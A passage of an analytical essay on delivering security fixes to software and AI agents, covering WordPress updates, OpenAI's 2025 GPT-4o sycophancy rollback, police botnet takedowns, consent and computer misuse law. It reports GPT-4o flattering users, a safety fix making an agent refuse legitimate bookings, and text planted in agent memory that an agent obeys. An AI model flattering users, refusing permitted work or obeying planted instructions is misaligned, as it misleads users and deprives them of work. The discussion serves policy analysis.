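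In September the hosting company 20i analysed 44 million sites and found that 88% of those running WordPress had outdated software (Rijo, 2026, *20i finds 88% of WordPress sites running outdated software as attacks rise*). Some of these sites may have received the July fix, because WordPress had published three more releases by late August, and a site that received 7.0.2 and nothing afterwards could count as outdated. Still, the figure is evidence that a platform's ability to push fixes doesn't keep every site up to date.

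Since June 2026, WordPress.org has held each new plugin release for up to 24 hours before sending it out automatically, so that people and an AI reviewer can examine it, according to WordPress' *Protect The Shire* (2026). In July, the review caught a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 users before any site received it through automatic updates, as WordPress later told plugin authors. But holding a fix for a day would leave sites exposed to a flaw that attackers exploit within hours. WordPress.org expects to cut the delay to minutes eventually.

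### A change of behaviour that reached everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update was meant to improve the model, but it made GPT-4o flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Although this update was not a safety fix, a safety fix to a hosted model would reach users the same way.

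OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Reversing the change was far easier for OpenAI than it had been for CrowdStrike, because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled and nobody had to touch a user's device. But the fault was much harder to notice than a crashed computer, since someone who has just been told that their business idea is brilliant may not see anything wrong. OpenAI began restoring the old model four days after the rollout started, whereas CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes.

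OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The trial failed because it measured users' approval, which the model was wrongly inclined to seek. A staged rollout of a behavioural change protects people only if its measurements can reveal the fault.

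Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. But the release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI also hadn't announced this update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to add a sycophancy test, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce small updates too.

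This kind of silence would be a particular nuisance for an AI agent's owner. If the agent suddenly starts approving bad invoices, the owner will probably first suspect their own instructions or a faulty tool.

### Testing a behavioural fix

Once CrowdStrike's engineers understood the fault, they could write a test that catches it every time by requiring a specific value in each place on the list. A fault in a model's behaviour seldom has such a precise test. To find out whether a model flatters too much, someone has to collect and judge many conversations, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them.

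Parts of a model's training also interact. OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A supplier therefore can't assume that two behavioural fixes that are safe separately will be safe together.

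AI agents are even harder to test, because each owner gives the model different instructions and tools. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, even before counting differences in instructions. Ordinary software also runs on varied systems, but a programmer can usually list which parts of a program a patch touches. A model's behavior depends on all of the owner's instructions together, and a sentence that was harmless with the old version may lead to a different action with the new one.

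Safety changes may also make a model refuse things it should do. Suppose a provider trains a model to ignore any instruction that arrives by email, to stop prompt injection. A plumber whose agent books jobs from customers' emails might find that it no longer books anything. The fix would be working as the provider intended, and the damage would be of the second kind, since the plumber relied on the old behaviour. Peigné and colleagues' "security tax", the loss of cooperation between agents after a defence is added, is a related side effect.

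Such a failure can also go unnoticed for a while. A program that can't find a file normally produces an error, but a model that declines a task produces a well-formed reply, which the harness may treat like any other. The plumber might learn of the problem only when a customer calls to ask why nobody came.

The provider of a hosted model can try a new version on large numbers of realistic tasks before release, and it can restore the old version centrally. Owners can help by keeping a set of typical tasks to run on each new version. But no provider can test every owner's setup, and most people who use an agent to sort their email will never write a test.

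It therefore makes sense to put a safety fix in the part of the agent where its effects are easiest to predict. If the problem is one faulty tool, disconnecting it harms only the people who use it, and the supplier can identify them in advance. Retraining the model to avoid the tool would also affect people who have never installed it.

### Version pinning

Owners can protect themselves from unexpected changes by pinning, which means setting an agent to use one exact version of a component until they choose another. For a rented model, they would request a fixed version rather than "chat-latest". They can then test a new version with their own tasks, instructions and tools before switching, which no supplier can do for them.

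Pinning a component to one version protects only that component. CrowdStrike's customers could stay on an older version of the program, but the file that crashed their computers came through the other channel. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's first fix altered the model's behaviour by changing its standing instructions, before the company replaced the model itself. An owner who wants an agent to behave consistently would need to pin the model, the program, the add-ons and the instructions. Even then, the agent's behaviour could still change if a website it uses changed its layout.

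Pinning also blocks fixes that an owner needs. An agent with a pinned model and an inattentive owner stays vulnerable for the same reason an unpatched copy of OpenClaw does. WordPress's practice of adapting security fixes for older versions is a good partial solution. WordPress VIP reports that sites on versions as old as 6.8 received the July 2026 fixes, so their owners got them without giving up the version they knew.

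The same approach should work for an agent's program and tools, which are ordinary code. It is harder to apply to a model, because training an old version to drop one behaviour can change others, leaving the owner with a different model under the same name. A provider could instead put a filter or permission rule around the old model without changing the model, but this may block some legitimate work.

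Pins on a rented model also expire. Any agent still pinned to the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will need another model once OpenAI withdraws that version in December 2026. OpenAI gave notice, but notice helps only if someone is still looking after the agent. An abandoned agent would probably stop working. Its owner might count that as damage, but stopping may be the safest outcome for an unmonitored agent that still holds passwords.

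## Repair by outsiders: police and security researchers

Outsiders sometimes repair a machine when its supplier has disappeared or its owner isn't paying attention. Since 2011, police forces have repaired several million infected computers, usually with permission from a court or prosecutor but seldom from the owners.

Outsiders can repair the machines in a botnet because each one regularly contacts a control server and runs the commands it receives. If police seize that server, or the web address that leads to it, and substitute their own server, the machines connect to the police server instead. If the police then send no commands, the criminals lose control but the malware stays on the machines. If the police command the malware to stop or delete itself, they are changing a stranger's computer, which makes the takedown an outside repair.

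American judges have repeatedly allowed substitute servers. When the Justice Department asked for an order against the Kelihos botnet, it cited earlier cases and told the court that the method had crippled the botnet in each one.

### Coreflood

Coreflood recorded people's keystrokes to steal from their bank accounts. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, it had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. On 12 April 2011 the government seized five control servers and 29 web addresses, and the FBI began answering the infected machines in place of those servers.

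The Coreflood malware kept collecting passwords even when its servers didn't reply, so a civil court order let the FBI send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running it. Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, and the FBI had to repeat the command each time.

The FBI would send the uninstall command only to computers whose owners had consented in writing, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Owners could also opt out of the stop command. Internet providers received lists of their infected customers and a standard notice to pass on. FBI offices contacted the organisations they could identify, including about 20 hospitals or health care companies, three airports and a police department.

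By June the FBI had removed Coreflood from some 19,000 PCs, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Scrubbed 19,000 PCs Snared By Coreflood Botnet* (2011). Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reported that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95%. Microsoft had helped through a channel that Windows users already accepted. In April it issued an extra edition of its monthly clean-up tool to deal with Coreflood, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*.

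The court papers also give a rough idea of how much the stop command contributed. Between 13 and 22 April, daily signals from infected American computers fell by nearly 90%. Signals from other countries fell by more than 75%, although the FBI sent no stop commands there and its warnings had probably reached few victims. The most likely explanation is that Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus programs could detect and remove it. Signals are an imperfect measure of infections, because a computer that restarts often sends more of them. Still, most of the decline would probably have happened if the FBI had seized the servers without sending any stop commands.

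The stop command was more useful for limiting harm while victims repaired their machines. *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes a hospital network that found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had already stopped, the staff could investigate and repair the machines without also having to keep data from leaking.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", according to Krebs on Security. That seems a harsh judgement of this operation, since the FBI limited it to one country, offered an opt-out and asked before deleting anything. The criticism now looks more justified as a worry about precedent, because later operations dropped the consent form.

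### Removal without asking

The table compares Coreflood with five later takedowns.

| Takedown | Machines | Who approved it | What the authorities changed | What they left alone | How owners heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands in the US | US civil court | Stopped the malware; removed it from about 19,000 PCs | Infected machines abroad | Internet providers and FBI offices |
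| Retadup, 2019 | 850,000, later 1.26 million | French prosecutor | Made the worm destroy itself | The owners' own software | No individual warning |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million | European authorities | Cut the malware off, then disabled it | Other malware on the same machines | Mainly national agencies and websites for checking email addresses |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | US court warrant | Deleted the intruders' way back in | The original flaw and other malware | FBI emails, or messages through providers |
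| Qakbot, 2023 | Over 700,000, including 200,000 in the US | US court warrant for the FBI's part | Uninstalled the malware | Other malware | Partner organisations and a breach-checking website |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | US court warrants | Made the malware delete itself | Infected USB drives | Internet providers |

Retadup was a worm that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The antivirus company Avast found that a particular reply from the control server would make the worm destroy itself, without running any new code on the victim's machine. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast took the idea to the French gendarmerie. It tested the method on its own machines and discussed the risks with the gendarmes before a prosecutor approved it in July 2019. Everyone involved kept the plan secret, because the worm's creators might have sent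 ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers if they had learned of it (Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup*).

Most of the victims lived in Latin America, where a French prosecutor has no authority, but no foreign state complained. In an article for InCyber, General Watin-Augouard, who heads a research centre at the gendarmerie's officer school, defends the decision to go ahead without warning the victims. He argues that tracing the owners would have taken too long and that official warnings give fraudsters something to imitate. He also points out that the infected computers contacted the police server, never the reverse, and so "requested their own « release »".

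The point about fraud is fair. The argument that the computers sent a request for the fix is weak, because the worm makes a PC contact the server and the owner hasn't agreed to anything. The lack of complaints doesn't prove much either when nobody has told the victims. Avast found better evidence of what owners wanted. The five most popular YouTube videos on removing Retadup had more than 250,000 views in total.

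The Emotet malware let other criminals install their own malware on the computers it infected. The Justice Department counted about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Foreign police put their own file on Emotet's servers, and the infected computers downloaded it in a routine update. This cut the computers off from the criminals at once, but German police delayed removing the malware for three months so that investigators could gather evidence and people could clean up their machines, according to International Business Times' *Dangerous Malware Disrupted From Operation Months After Uninstalling Delay*. CyberScoop's *Law enforcement delivers final blow to Emotet* describes the last step in April 2021, which kept the malware from starting automatically.

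The delay was reasonable. Deleting Emotet would not have removed whatever its customers had installed, as CPO Magazine explains, and an owner who saw no trace of Emotet might not have looked further. But the police also had their own interest in the timing, which is one reason to be wary of letting them decide alone what is best for an owner.

In early 2021 attackers broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Some owners patched the flaw but missed the web shells, and others did nothing. In April the FBI entered hundreds of servers through the web shells, rather than through a control server, then copied the shells as evidence and deleted them. It didn't install Microsoft's patch, so unpatched servers remained open to the same attack.

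In 2023 the FBI redirected computers infected with the Qakbot malware to its own servers, which sent them an uninstaller. Qakbot spread through spam and targeted critical industries worldwide, according to the warrant application (Justice Department, 2023). The Justice Department said the uninstaller was meant to "untether" each computer from the botnet so that criminals couldn't use Qakbot to install anything more.

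The PlugX operation was smaller. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) explains that the FBI used a French method to make this Chinese spying tool delete itself. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted PlugX's control server since September 2023, roughly ten times the number of computers and networks the FBI cleaned. One computer can use many addresses over a year, so the FBI didn't necessarily miss nine in ten.

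These repairs didn't always last. Emotet was spreading again by November 2021, and new Qakbot attacks appeared in December 2023. The police had removed one infection from each machine, but the owner could still open another malicious attachment.

### Did the police patch anything?

In all six takedowns in the table, police removed an intruder's code but didn't patch the owner's software. The same is mostly true of the FBI's 2022 operation against Cyclops Blink, malware that Russian military intelligence had put on firewall devices. When the Justice Department announced the removal, it told victims that they still had to deal with the vulnerability themselves.

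But the FBI also changed the owners' settings by closing the ports that the Russians had used to manage those firewalls from outside. It has since made similar changes to routers. In 2024 it changed the firewall rules on routers infected with Moobot malware to keep Russian hackers out until the owners could act. The Justice Department described the change as reversible. According to SecurityWeek, the FBI also deleted malware from hundreds of routers and changed settings in its operation against the KV Botnet, which Chinese hackers used.

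Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced on 7 April 2026, went further. Russian military intelligence had logged in to TP-Link routers with stolen passwords and changed the setting that controls where a router looks up internet addresses. People trying to open their email could end up at a Russian server. The official account mentions altered settings but no malware, so the repair restored the settings and blocked the attackers' way in.

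iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the FBI did this to thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge. "Patched" is a little misleading, because the FBI left the router's own software as it was and urged owners to update it. The FBI had tested its commands on the affected models, and owners could undo the changes with the reset button. It was also working with internet providers to tell them what had happened.

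Police have changed owners' settings as well as removing malware, but no official account of these operations describes them installing a supplier's patch. Their caution makes sense because the effects of deleting one known file are far easier to predict than those of updating an organisation's email server. It also leaves the owner to install the patch, which is the slowest part of the repair.

Masquerade was unusual for 2026, since other large operations that year concentrated on the criminals' servers:

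- In March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru and three other botnets made up largely of routers and webcams. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes disrupting their control servers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the botnets had hijacked more than three million devices.
- In June, Dutch police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre acted against 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million devices, according to NCSC (2026).
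- At the end of August, CrowdStrike and several governments disrupted Sality, whose infected computers passed orders to each other. A non-profit group, the Shadowserver Foundation, then worked with internet providers to find and help the victims (Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*).

None of these official announcements mentions a command to clean the infected devices. Without one, a great deal of malware stays in place, but the Coreflood figures suggest that seizing the servers alone can achieve a lot.

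### Harm to owners and bystanders

There is no public report of any of the six takedowns causing an outage like the one Welchia caused at the Navy, which is encouraging given that they reached more than three million machines. The authorities limited the risk by testing their commands, sending them only to infected machines and keeping the ability to stop at any time by switching off a server.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because it comes largely from the agencies and companies that carried out the repairs, and nobody appears to have surveyed the computers' owners. If a removal command crashed one PC in 10,000, it would have affected about 160 of Emotet's victims, and most of them would have blamed Windows or the malware.

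The clearest harm came from an operation that didn't clean any computers. The company No-IP gives people a fixed web name for a device whose internet address keeps changing, such as a home security camera. Criminals used the service too. On 30 June 2014 Microsoft took control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains, under a court order that No-IP had no chance to oppose beforehand. Microsoft meant to block the criminals' names and let everyone else's traffic through, but its servers couldn't handle the load. No-IP said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working.

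Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. It later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. The people who lost their connections did not have infected machines and had no part in the dispute. Anyone planning a takedown therefore has to consider everyone who depends on the seized address or service, as well as the owners of infected machines.

### Researchers who held back

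Security researchers have sometimes had the same power over a botnet as the police and decided not to use it. In 2008 a team at the security company TippingPoint worked out how to take over machines in the Kraken botnet and send them a program that would remove the malware. The team argued about whether to do it. One member, David Endler, objected that an infected computer might be keeping someone alive, and the company left the machines alone.

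Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, faced a similar choice in early 2009, when they controlled the Torpig botnet for ten days. They decided against sending the machines even an empty list of banks to target, because they couldn't predict what the change would do to an infected computer in a hospital. Instead, they gave information about the victims to the authorities and banks.

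The FBI's list of Coreflood victims shows that botnets do contain hospital computers. The agency's stop command reached about 2,000 of them in one network, and the only reported result was helpful. One good outcome doesn't show that the next command will be safe, but it is evidence against treating the presence of hospital computers as a reason never to act.

David Dittrich, Felix Leder and Tillmann Werner examined the dilemma in *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (2010). Leder and Werner knew it first-hand from studying how to take apart the Storm botnet. The three used Storm and another long-lived botnet, Conficker, to consider how a remote clean-up would affect the owners of infected computers, other researchers, police investigations and the criminals, and what kind of emergency would justify more drastic action. They set out the arguments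 on each side and deliberately gave no verdict.

The list of people affected is useful because a researcher who thinks only of the owner of an infected machine would clean the machine immediately, which could destroy evidence that police need to catch whoever infected it. This conflict caused the three-month delay with Emotet.

In September 2023 the French company Sekoia paid a few dollars for the internet address of an abandoned PlugX control server and found that it could order the infected machines to clean themselves. One method would remove the malware from the computer but leave it on any infected USB drive, so it could come back. A more thorough method would also change the contents of people's drives. Rather than send either command on its own authority, Sekoia offered the choice to national authorities in April 2024, each for the machines in its own country, and the French and American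 clean-ups followed. During the months of waiting, anyone else who gained control of the address could have commanded the victims' computers.

### The abandoned Popcorn Time updater

Eye Security, a Dutch security company, noticed a program on a client's laptop that kept trying to reach an unregistered web address. The program was the updater for Time4Popcorn, an abandoned version of Popcorn Time, a free app for streaming pirated films that was popular about a decade ago. Eye Security registered the address itself and received about 50 requests a second.

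The updater would install anything sent from the address, without checking the sender, and give it full control of the computer. Eye Security estimated that the updater was still running on 2.5 to 3 million Windows computers and 250,000 to 350,000 Macs. Anyone who had registered the address first could have controlled a very large botnet almost for free.

In November 2025 Eye Security began sending an update that stopped Popcorn Time's updater and kept it from restarting. The update deleted no files and collected no data. By March 2026 the requests had fallen by 98%, and the company stopped after sending more than two million updates (The Hacker News, *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater*, 2026). It then handed 15 web addresses to the Shadowserver Foundation (Antipov, *Мёртвый Popcorn Time едва не воскрес ботнетом на миллионах компьютеров*, 2026).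 The app is still unsafe because it relies on a browser engine from 2014, and the researchers advise people to delete it.

The Hacker News reports only that Eye Security took legal advice, and names no court, police force or agency that approved the action. The early coverage doesn't quote outside critics, and much of the published doubt comes from the company itself. According to InternetUA's *Дослідники вимкнули Time4Popcorn через ризик створення ботнету* (2026), Eye Security admitted that its method raised ethical questions but said the only alternative was to do nothing.

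Eye Security could have kept the addresses and sent nothing. That would have kept the addresses out of criminals' hands without changing anyone's computer, but it would have protected people less well, because some of the old update addresses had passed to other owners and an attacker on the same network could have tampered with the unencrypted requests. Eye Security could also have taken its working method to the authorities, as Avast and Sekoia had done.

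The company's treatment of antivirus software is harder to defend. Soon after the operation began, some antivirus programs flagged the update as malware and blocked it. Eye Security reworked the file until only one of them still flagged it. The company had a practical reason, since every blocked update left a dangerous updater running. But owners install antivirus software to keep out unknown programs that disable parts of the system, and for most of these owners it was the only way to refuse the update.

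Eye Security compared its operation to the police update against Emotet. It acknowledged that people had chosen to install Popcorn Time, unlike Emotet, but argued that none of them had chosen to have a forgotten updater running for years. That argument is fair for most of them, because an updater with no supplier is useless.

The repair also had an advantage over Wifatch and Hajime, the worms that protected household devices but left their creators in control. Once Eye Security's update worked, the old updater no longer gave anyone a way in, including Eye Security. But for several months, a private company could run any program it liked on millions of computers, whose owners had to trust its intentions and security without knowing it existed.

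The operation probably did more good than harm. It made a small change to a dangerous component that no longer had a supplier to repair it, and there are no reports of damage. It would be a poor precedent for software that still has a supplier, or for a less careful company.

### When the owner wrote the instruction

Almost nobody wants malware on their computer, though the Justice Department let people opt out of the Coreflood order "if for some reason they want to keep Coreflood running". The owner of an AI agent, however, may have deliberately written the instruction that a fix would remove.

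Suppose an agent's memory contains the line "send a copy of every invoice to our outside accountant", followed by an email address. An attacker might have planted it, or the owner might have hired an accountant. An outsider would have to read the owner's correspondence to find out which. In the Coreflood case, the government could promise never to look at anything stored on a victim's computer because it didn't need to. Outsiders repairing an agent's instructions often couldn't make that promise.

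Operation Masquerade is the closest precedent, since the FBI had to tell bad settings from good ones. It recognized the bad ones because they pointed to servers it knew Russian intelligence controlled. An outsider could likewise recognize a bad instruction in an agent if the instruction sent data to a known criminal address. Finding the same sentence in thousands of agents would be much weaker evidence that it was malicious, because people also copy instructions from popular guides.

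The FBI stopped the Coreflood malware first and asked computer owners before removing it. This approach is attractive, but it would be more disruptive for the owner of an agent. Coreflood did no work for the people whose computers it infected, so they lost nothing when it stopped. If a plumber uses an agent to take bookings, pausing the agent would stop the bookings. It would be better to block only the suspicious action, in a way the owner can easily reverse, and then ask before repairing the agent.

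Outsiders may also have no control server to take over, because text planted in an agent's memory can work through the owner's tools and rented model without contacting the attacker for orders. But if the stolen data goes to one place, police could seize that address without touching any agent. They would first need to check who else uses it, to avoid cutting off legitimate users, as happened to No-IP's customers.

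Warning the owners might be easier than it was with Retadup, since many agents run on rented servers and the hosting company knows who pays the bill. The warning should go to that person, not the agent, which ought to distrust any message telling it to delete an instruction.

The closest parallel to the Popcorn Time case would be an abandoned add-on. If its supplier disappeared and its update address became available, a researcher could register the address and switch off the updater, and few owners would have reason to object. Using the same access to delete a line from the owner's stored instructions would be much harder to justify, even if the line looked dangerous, because the owner might have intended it.

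## Consent: whose permission a fix needs

Eye Security never asked the people who still had Popcorn Time's updater, but it could plausibly claim that they would have agreed. That is weaker than a signed form and stronger than nothing. A fix can rest on any of four kinds of permission:

1. **Specific:** the owner knows about this fix and agrees to it.
2. **Advance:** the owner agreed earlier, through a contract or a setting, to fixes of this sort.
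3. **Presumed:** nobody asked, but a reasonable owner would agree.
4. **None:** the fixer overrides the owner to protect other people.

An owner's specific permission can justify almost any change to their agent, including a risky one or one that rewrites their instructions, but only if the owner understands what they are approving. Someone who had to approve a fix for each of OpenClaw's many security advisories would soon click "yes" without reading. An owner also can't accept risks for other people. When a clinic agrees to an experimental fix, it doesn't have consent from the patients whose records the agent handles.

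Advance permission suits routine fixes from a supplier the owner chose. It covers what the owner could reasonably have expected, so it weakens as a fix becomes more unusual. CrowdStrike customers who had chosen an older version, for example, had little reason to expect a new file that could crash their computers. Advance permission is also weak if the owner never saw the setting that grants it. Automatic updates may be a good default, but an owner's leaving them on is poor evidence that the owner decided to accept them. The supplier is then presuming permission, although the owner can still find the setting and turn it off.

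Doctors presume permission when they treat an unconscious patient. Presumed permission can also justify a small, urgent step when the fixer can't reach an agent's owner, but it ends as soon as the owner says no. It works badly when a fix is applied to many agents at once. If 95% of owners would welcome a fix, someone who repairs one agent will probably be right, but repairing a million will override about 50,000 owners who would have refused, and the fixer usually won't know which ones.

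An override doesn't depend on the owner's agreement, so it still holds if the owner refuses. But only harm to others can justify it, so it can't be used for a fix that mainly protects the owner.

### A burst pipe in a locked flat

Water is coming through a ceiling while the owner of the flat above is on a plane, so the building's caretaker breaks the lock, closes the valve and leaves a note. The caretaker can easily presume the owner's permission, since the water is ruining the owner's floor too. The damage downstairs would justify going in even if the owner objected. If the lease lets the caretaker enter in an emergency, the owner has also given permission in advance.

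The permission covers only closing the valve and perhaps moving a rug, not replacing the boiler or reading the letters on the table. If the corridor has another valve, the caretaker has no reason to break the lock.

The equivalent is an AI agent that is already sending fraudulent messages to its owner's customers while the owner can't be reached. Blocking those messages is like closing the valve, and a hosting company can sometimes do it from outside, as with the valve in the corridor. But many safety fixes close a flaw that nobody has yet used against the agent. Those fixes are more like replacing old pipes, and a plumber may not break into every flat in the city to do that, even though old pipes do burst.

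### A hospital that is still testing

A hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. When the supplier releases a fix, the hospital delays installing it until staff can test it with their other systems.

The hospital has considered this fix and decided to wait, so nobody can assume they have its permission. It also withdrew any permission it had given through the automatic update setting when it turned that setting off. Its contract might still give the supplier a legal right to install urgent fixes, but using that right against the hospital's explicit refusal would effectively override its decision.

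Whether the hospital is right to wait depends on numbers that neither side fully knows. Suppose the untested update has a 2% chance of stopping the scheduler for a day, and testing would catch the fault. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance of getting in each day. Ten days of testing then removes the 2% risk of a lost day but adds about a 1% risk of a break-in, so waiting is better unless a break-in is more than twice as bad as a lost day. The supplier probably knows more about the attackers, but the hospital knows what a lost day would do to its patients, and a supplier that forces the update ignores that knowledge.

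The argument for overriding the hospital is that its patients, whose records might leak, didn't choose the delay. But the same patients would suffer if the fix forced the hospital to cancel operations, and the hospital is responsible for both risks. It could reduce the danger in the meantime by cutting the agent off from outside email. Even a careful delay can end badly, as the US Navy's did with Welchia. If the hospital has been "testing" for a year without taking any precautions, its refusal deserves much less respect.

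### An agent that accepts a fix on its own

One owner's agent sends a fix to another owner's agent, which installs it without telling its owner. Did that owner consent?

There is a serious case for letting an agent accept a fix on its owner's behalf. People already let agents buy things and answer customers, and a business is normally bound by what its employee agrees to while doing a delegated job. If owners could disown every acceptance that turned out badly, other people would bear the harm. The agent may also check a fix more thoroughly than its owner would, and it can do so at any hour. Waiting for the owner to confirm would bring back the delay that automatic fixes are supposed to remove.

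Permission to do a job doesn't include permission to change its terms. An office manager who is allowed to order paper can't rewrite their own employment contract. A safety fix often changes the agent's tools, limits or instructions, which are the terms on which the owner delegated the work. The sender can't justify the fix just by saying that the agent appeared to have authority to accept it. With a human employee, the employer must have done something to create that appearance, and putting an agent online to take bookings doesn't suggest that strangers may reprogram it.

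The agent's acceptance is also poor evidence that the fix is good. An agent that needs fixing because it obeys planted text will accept a malicious "fix" just as readily. In the Cowpox simulation, ordinary agents took in the cure without judging it. An owner who isn't told about the fix can't object to it, undo it or connect it with a fault that appears a week later.

The worry about disowning decisions comes from confusing liability with consent. Because an owner chose to run an agent, they may have to compensate a customer it misled after it was altered, even if they never agreed to the alteration.

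An agent's acceptance of a fix should count as its owner's consent only if the owner authorised that kind of change from that source in advance. Even then, the agent should report what it installed. An owner can also approve an unauthorised fix afterwards by deciding to keep it, but only once they know about it.

### Harm to others and compulsory vaccination

Compulsory vaccination is the natural comparison for an override, because it also imposes a precaution on one person partly to protect others. The argument needs six premises:

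1. An unrepaired agent puts other people at serious risk.
2. Its owner has a duty to remove that risk if the cost is low.
3. The fix removes most of the risk.
4. The fix does the owner little harm.
5. Nothing less intrusive would work nearly as well.
6. Whoever imposes the fix has the authority to do so and answers for mistakes.

The first premise fits best when an attack can spread from agent to agent, as measles spreads between people. Unlike with measles, though, the victim's loss usually involves a criminal who exploits the owner's neglect. This reduces the owner's blame but doesn't remove it, just as someone who leaves a gun unlocked shares some responsibility for what a thief does with it.

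The duty in the second premise is easy to accept, but it is harder for some owners to meet than others. A fix that takes a large company an hour might make a plumber lose a week of bookings. An owner who doesn't know about the danger also hasn't refused to act on it, so the duty is first a reason to tell them.

The third premise is better supported for vaccines, which regulators normally approve only after large trials, whereas a supplier may have tested an urgent fix for a few days. How many owners need the fix depends on the attack. According to the spread equation, an attack that passes between agents can die out even if some owners refuse the fix. But if an attacker scans the internet and breaks into each agent directly, every unrepaired agent stays as exposed as before. The comparison with vaccination is therefore closest for attacks that spread between agents, where forcing the last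 few owners to accept the fix matters least.

Software has an advantage on the fourth premise because a fix changes property and can often be undone, whereas a vaccine enters someone's body and can't be taken out again. That is a good reason to accept compulsion more readily for software. But doctors know many of the conditions that make a vaccine dangerous, while a supplier knows much less about each owner's setup.

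The owner may know of a dependency that the fixer can't see. Suppose a pharmacy's agent orders medicines over an old, insecure connection because the wholesaler offers no other. A fix that closes the connection could be right for nearly everyone else but leave the pharmacy without medicines. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, addresses a similar problem for manufacturers. If a product needs to follow a common standard whose security is out of date, the manufacturer should reduce the risk in another way, such as limiting the product to trusted environments.

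An owner who objects to a fix because of a dependency can name the system concerned in one sentence, and the fixer can often check the claim. Although an owner could invent a dependency to avoid updating, a specific objection of this kind deserves far more weight than silence.

The fifth premise is often false, because someone can warn the owner, block the dangerous traffic or disconnect one faulty tool. These steps require less knowledge of the owner's setup than a full repair. They can still cause harm, for example by stopping an agent's work when its email is blocked, but the owner can usually see what happened and reverse it.

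Compulsory vaccination is usually not done by force. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccination in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Many schools turn unvaccinated pupils away but don't vaccinate them against their parents' wishes. People subject to such rules know what the authorities want and can refuse if they accept the consequences, and many rules have medical exemptions. The equivalent for AI agents is a service that refuses connections from unrepaired copies, or a lockout like Claude Code's. The comparison supports these measures much better than it supports changing someone's agent without telling them.

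Self-spreading fixes have a closer medical parallel in the oral polio vaccine. It contains a weakened live virus that vaccinated children can pass to others, protecting some people who never agreed to be vaccinated. In places where few people are vaccinated, the virus has occasionally regained the ability to cause paralysis. Health authorities have decades of data to weigh that risk, but nobody has comparable data for fixes that spread between AI agents.

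The sixth premise distinguishes a public authority from a helpful stranger. Legislatures authorise vaccination rules, courts can review them, and several countries compensate the few people vaccines injure. A repair worm from an anonymous author comes with no such authorisation, review or compensation.

### Strangers and the police

In Britain and the United States, good intentions don't make an uninvited repair lawful. The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer to try to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Altering a program or data counts as access, so changing one line of an agent's stored instructions could be an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

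The maximum sentence rises to ten years if the person intends to impair the computer or is reckless about doing so, even if the impairment is temporary. The Act has no defence for good intentions, and a fixer who forces thousands of restarts without caring what they interrupt would be taking a serious legal risk. The maximum rises to 14 years for a reckless act that creates a significant risk of serious damage, such as disruption to health services, and to life imprisonment where the damage is to life, health or national security.

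The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2015). It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and it covers nearly any computer on the internet. Someone who breaks in just to check which version an agent is running may therefore have committed an offence before repairing anything.

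Other parts of the law cover damage, which the law defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. A fixer could argue that a successful repair impairs nothing, but that is harder to argue if the repair forces a restart. Intentional damage to ten or more computers within a year carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence.

Victims can also sue in some circumstances, for example if their losses total at least $5,000 in a year. Those losses include the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, so even a harmless repair could lead to a claim if it sent an IT department searching for an attacker. But the law doesn't allow such suits over negligently designed software, so an owner whose shop stops working after a supplier's careless update would probably have to rely on contract law or some other claim.

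Both countries' laws make exceptions for police acting with legal authority. In the United States, that authority often comes from a warrant under Rule 41 of the criminal procedure rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains why the rule changed in 2016. Until then, judges could generally authorise searches only in their own districts, and the government argued that a large botnet might require 94 simultaneous warrants, one for each federal district.

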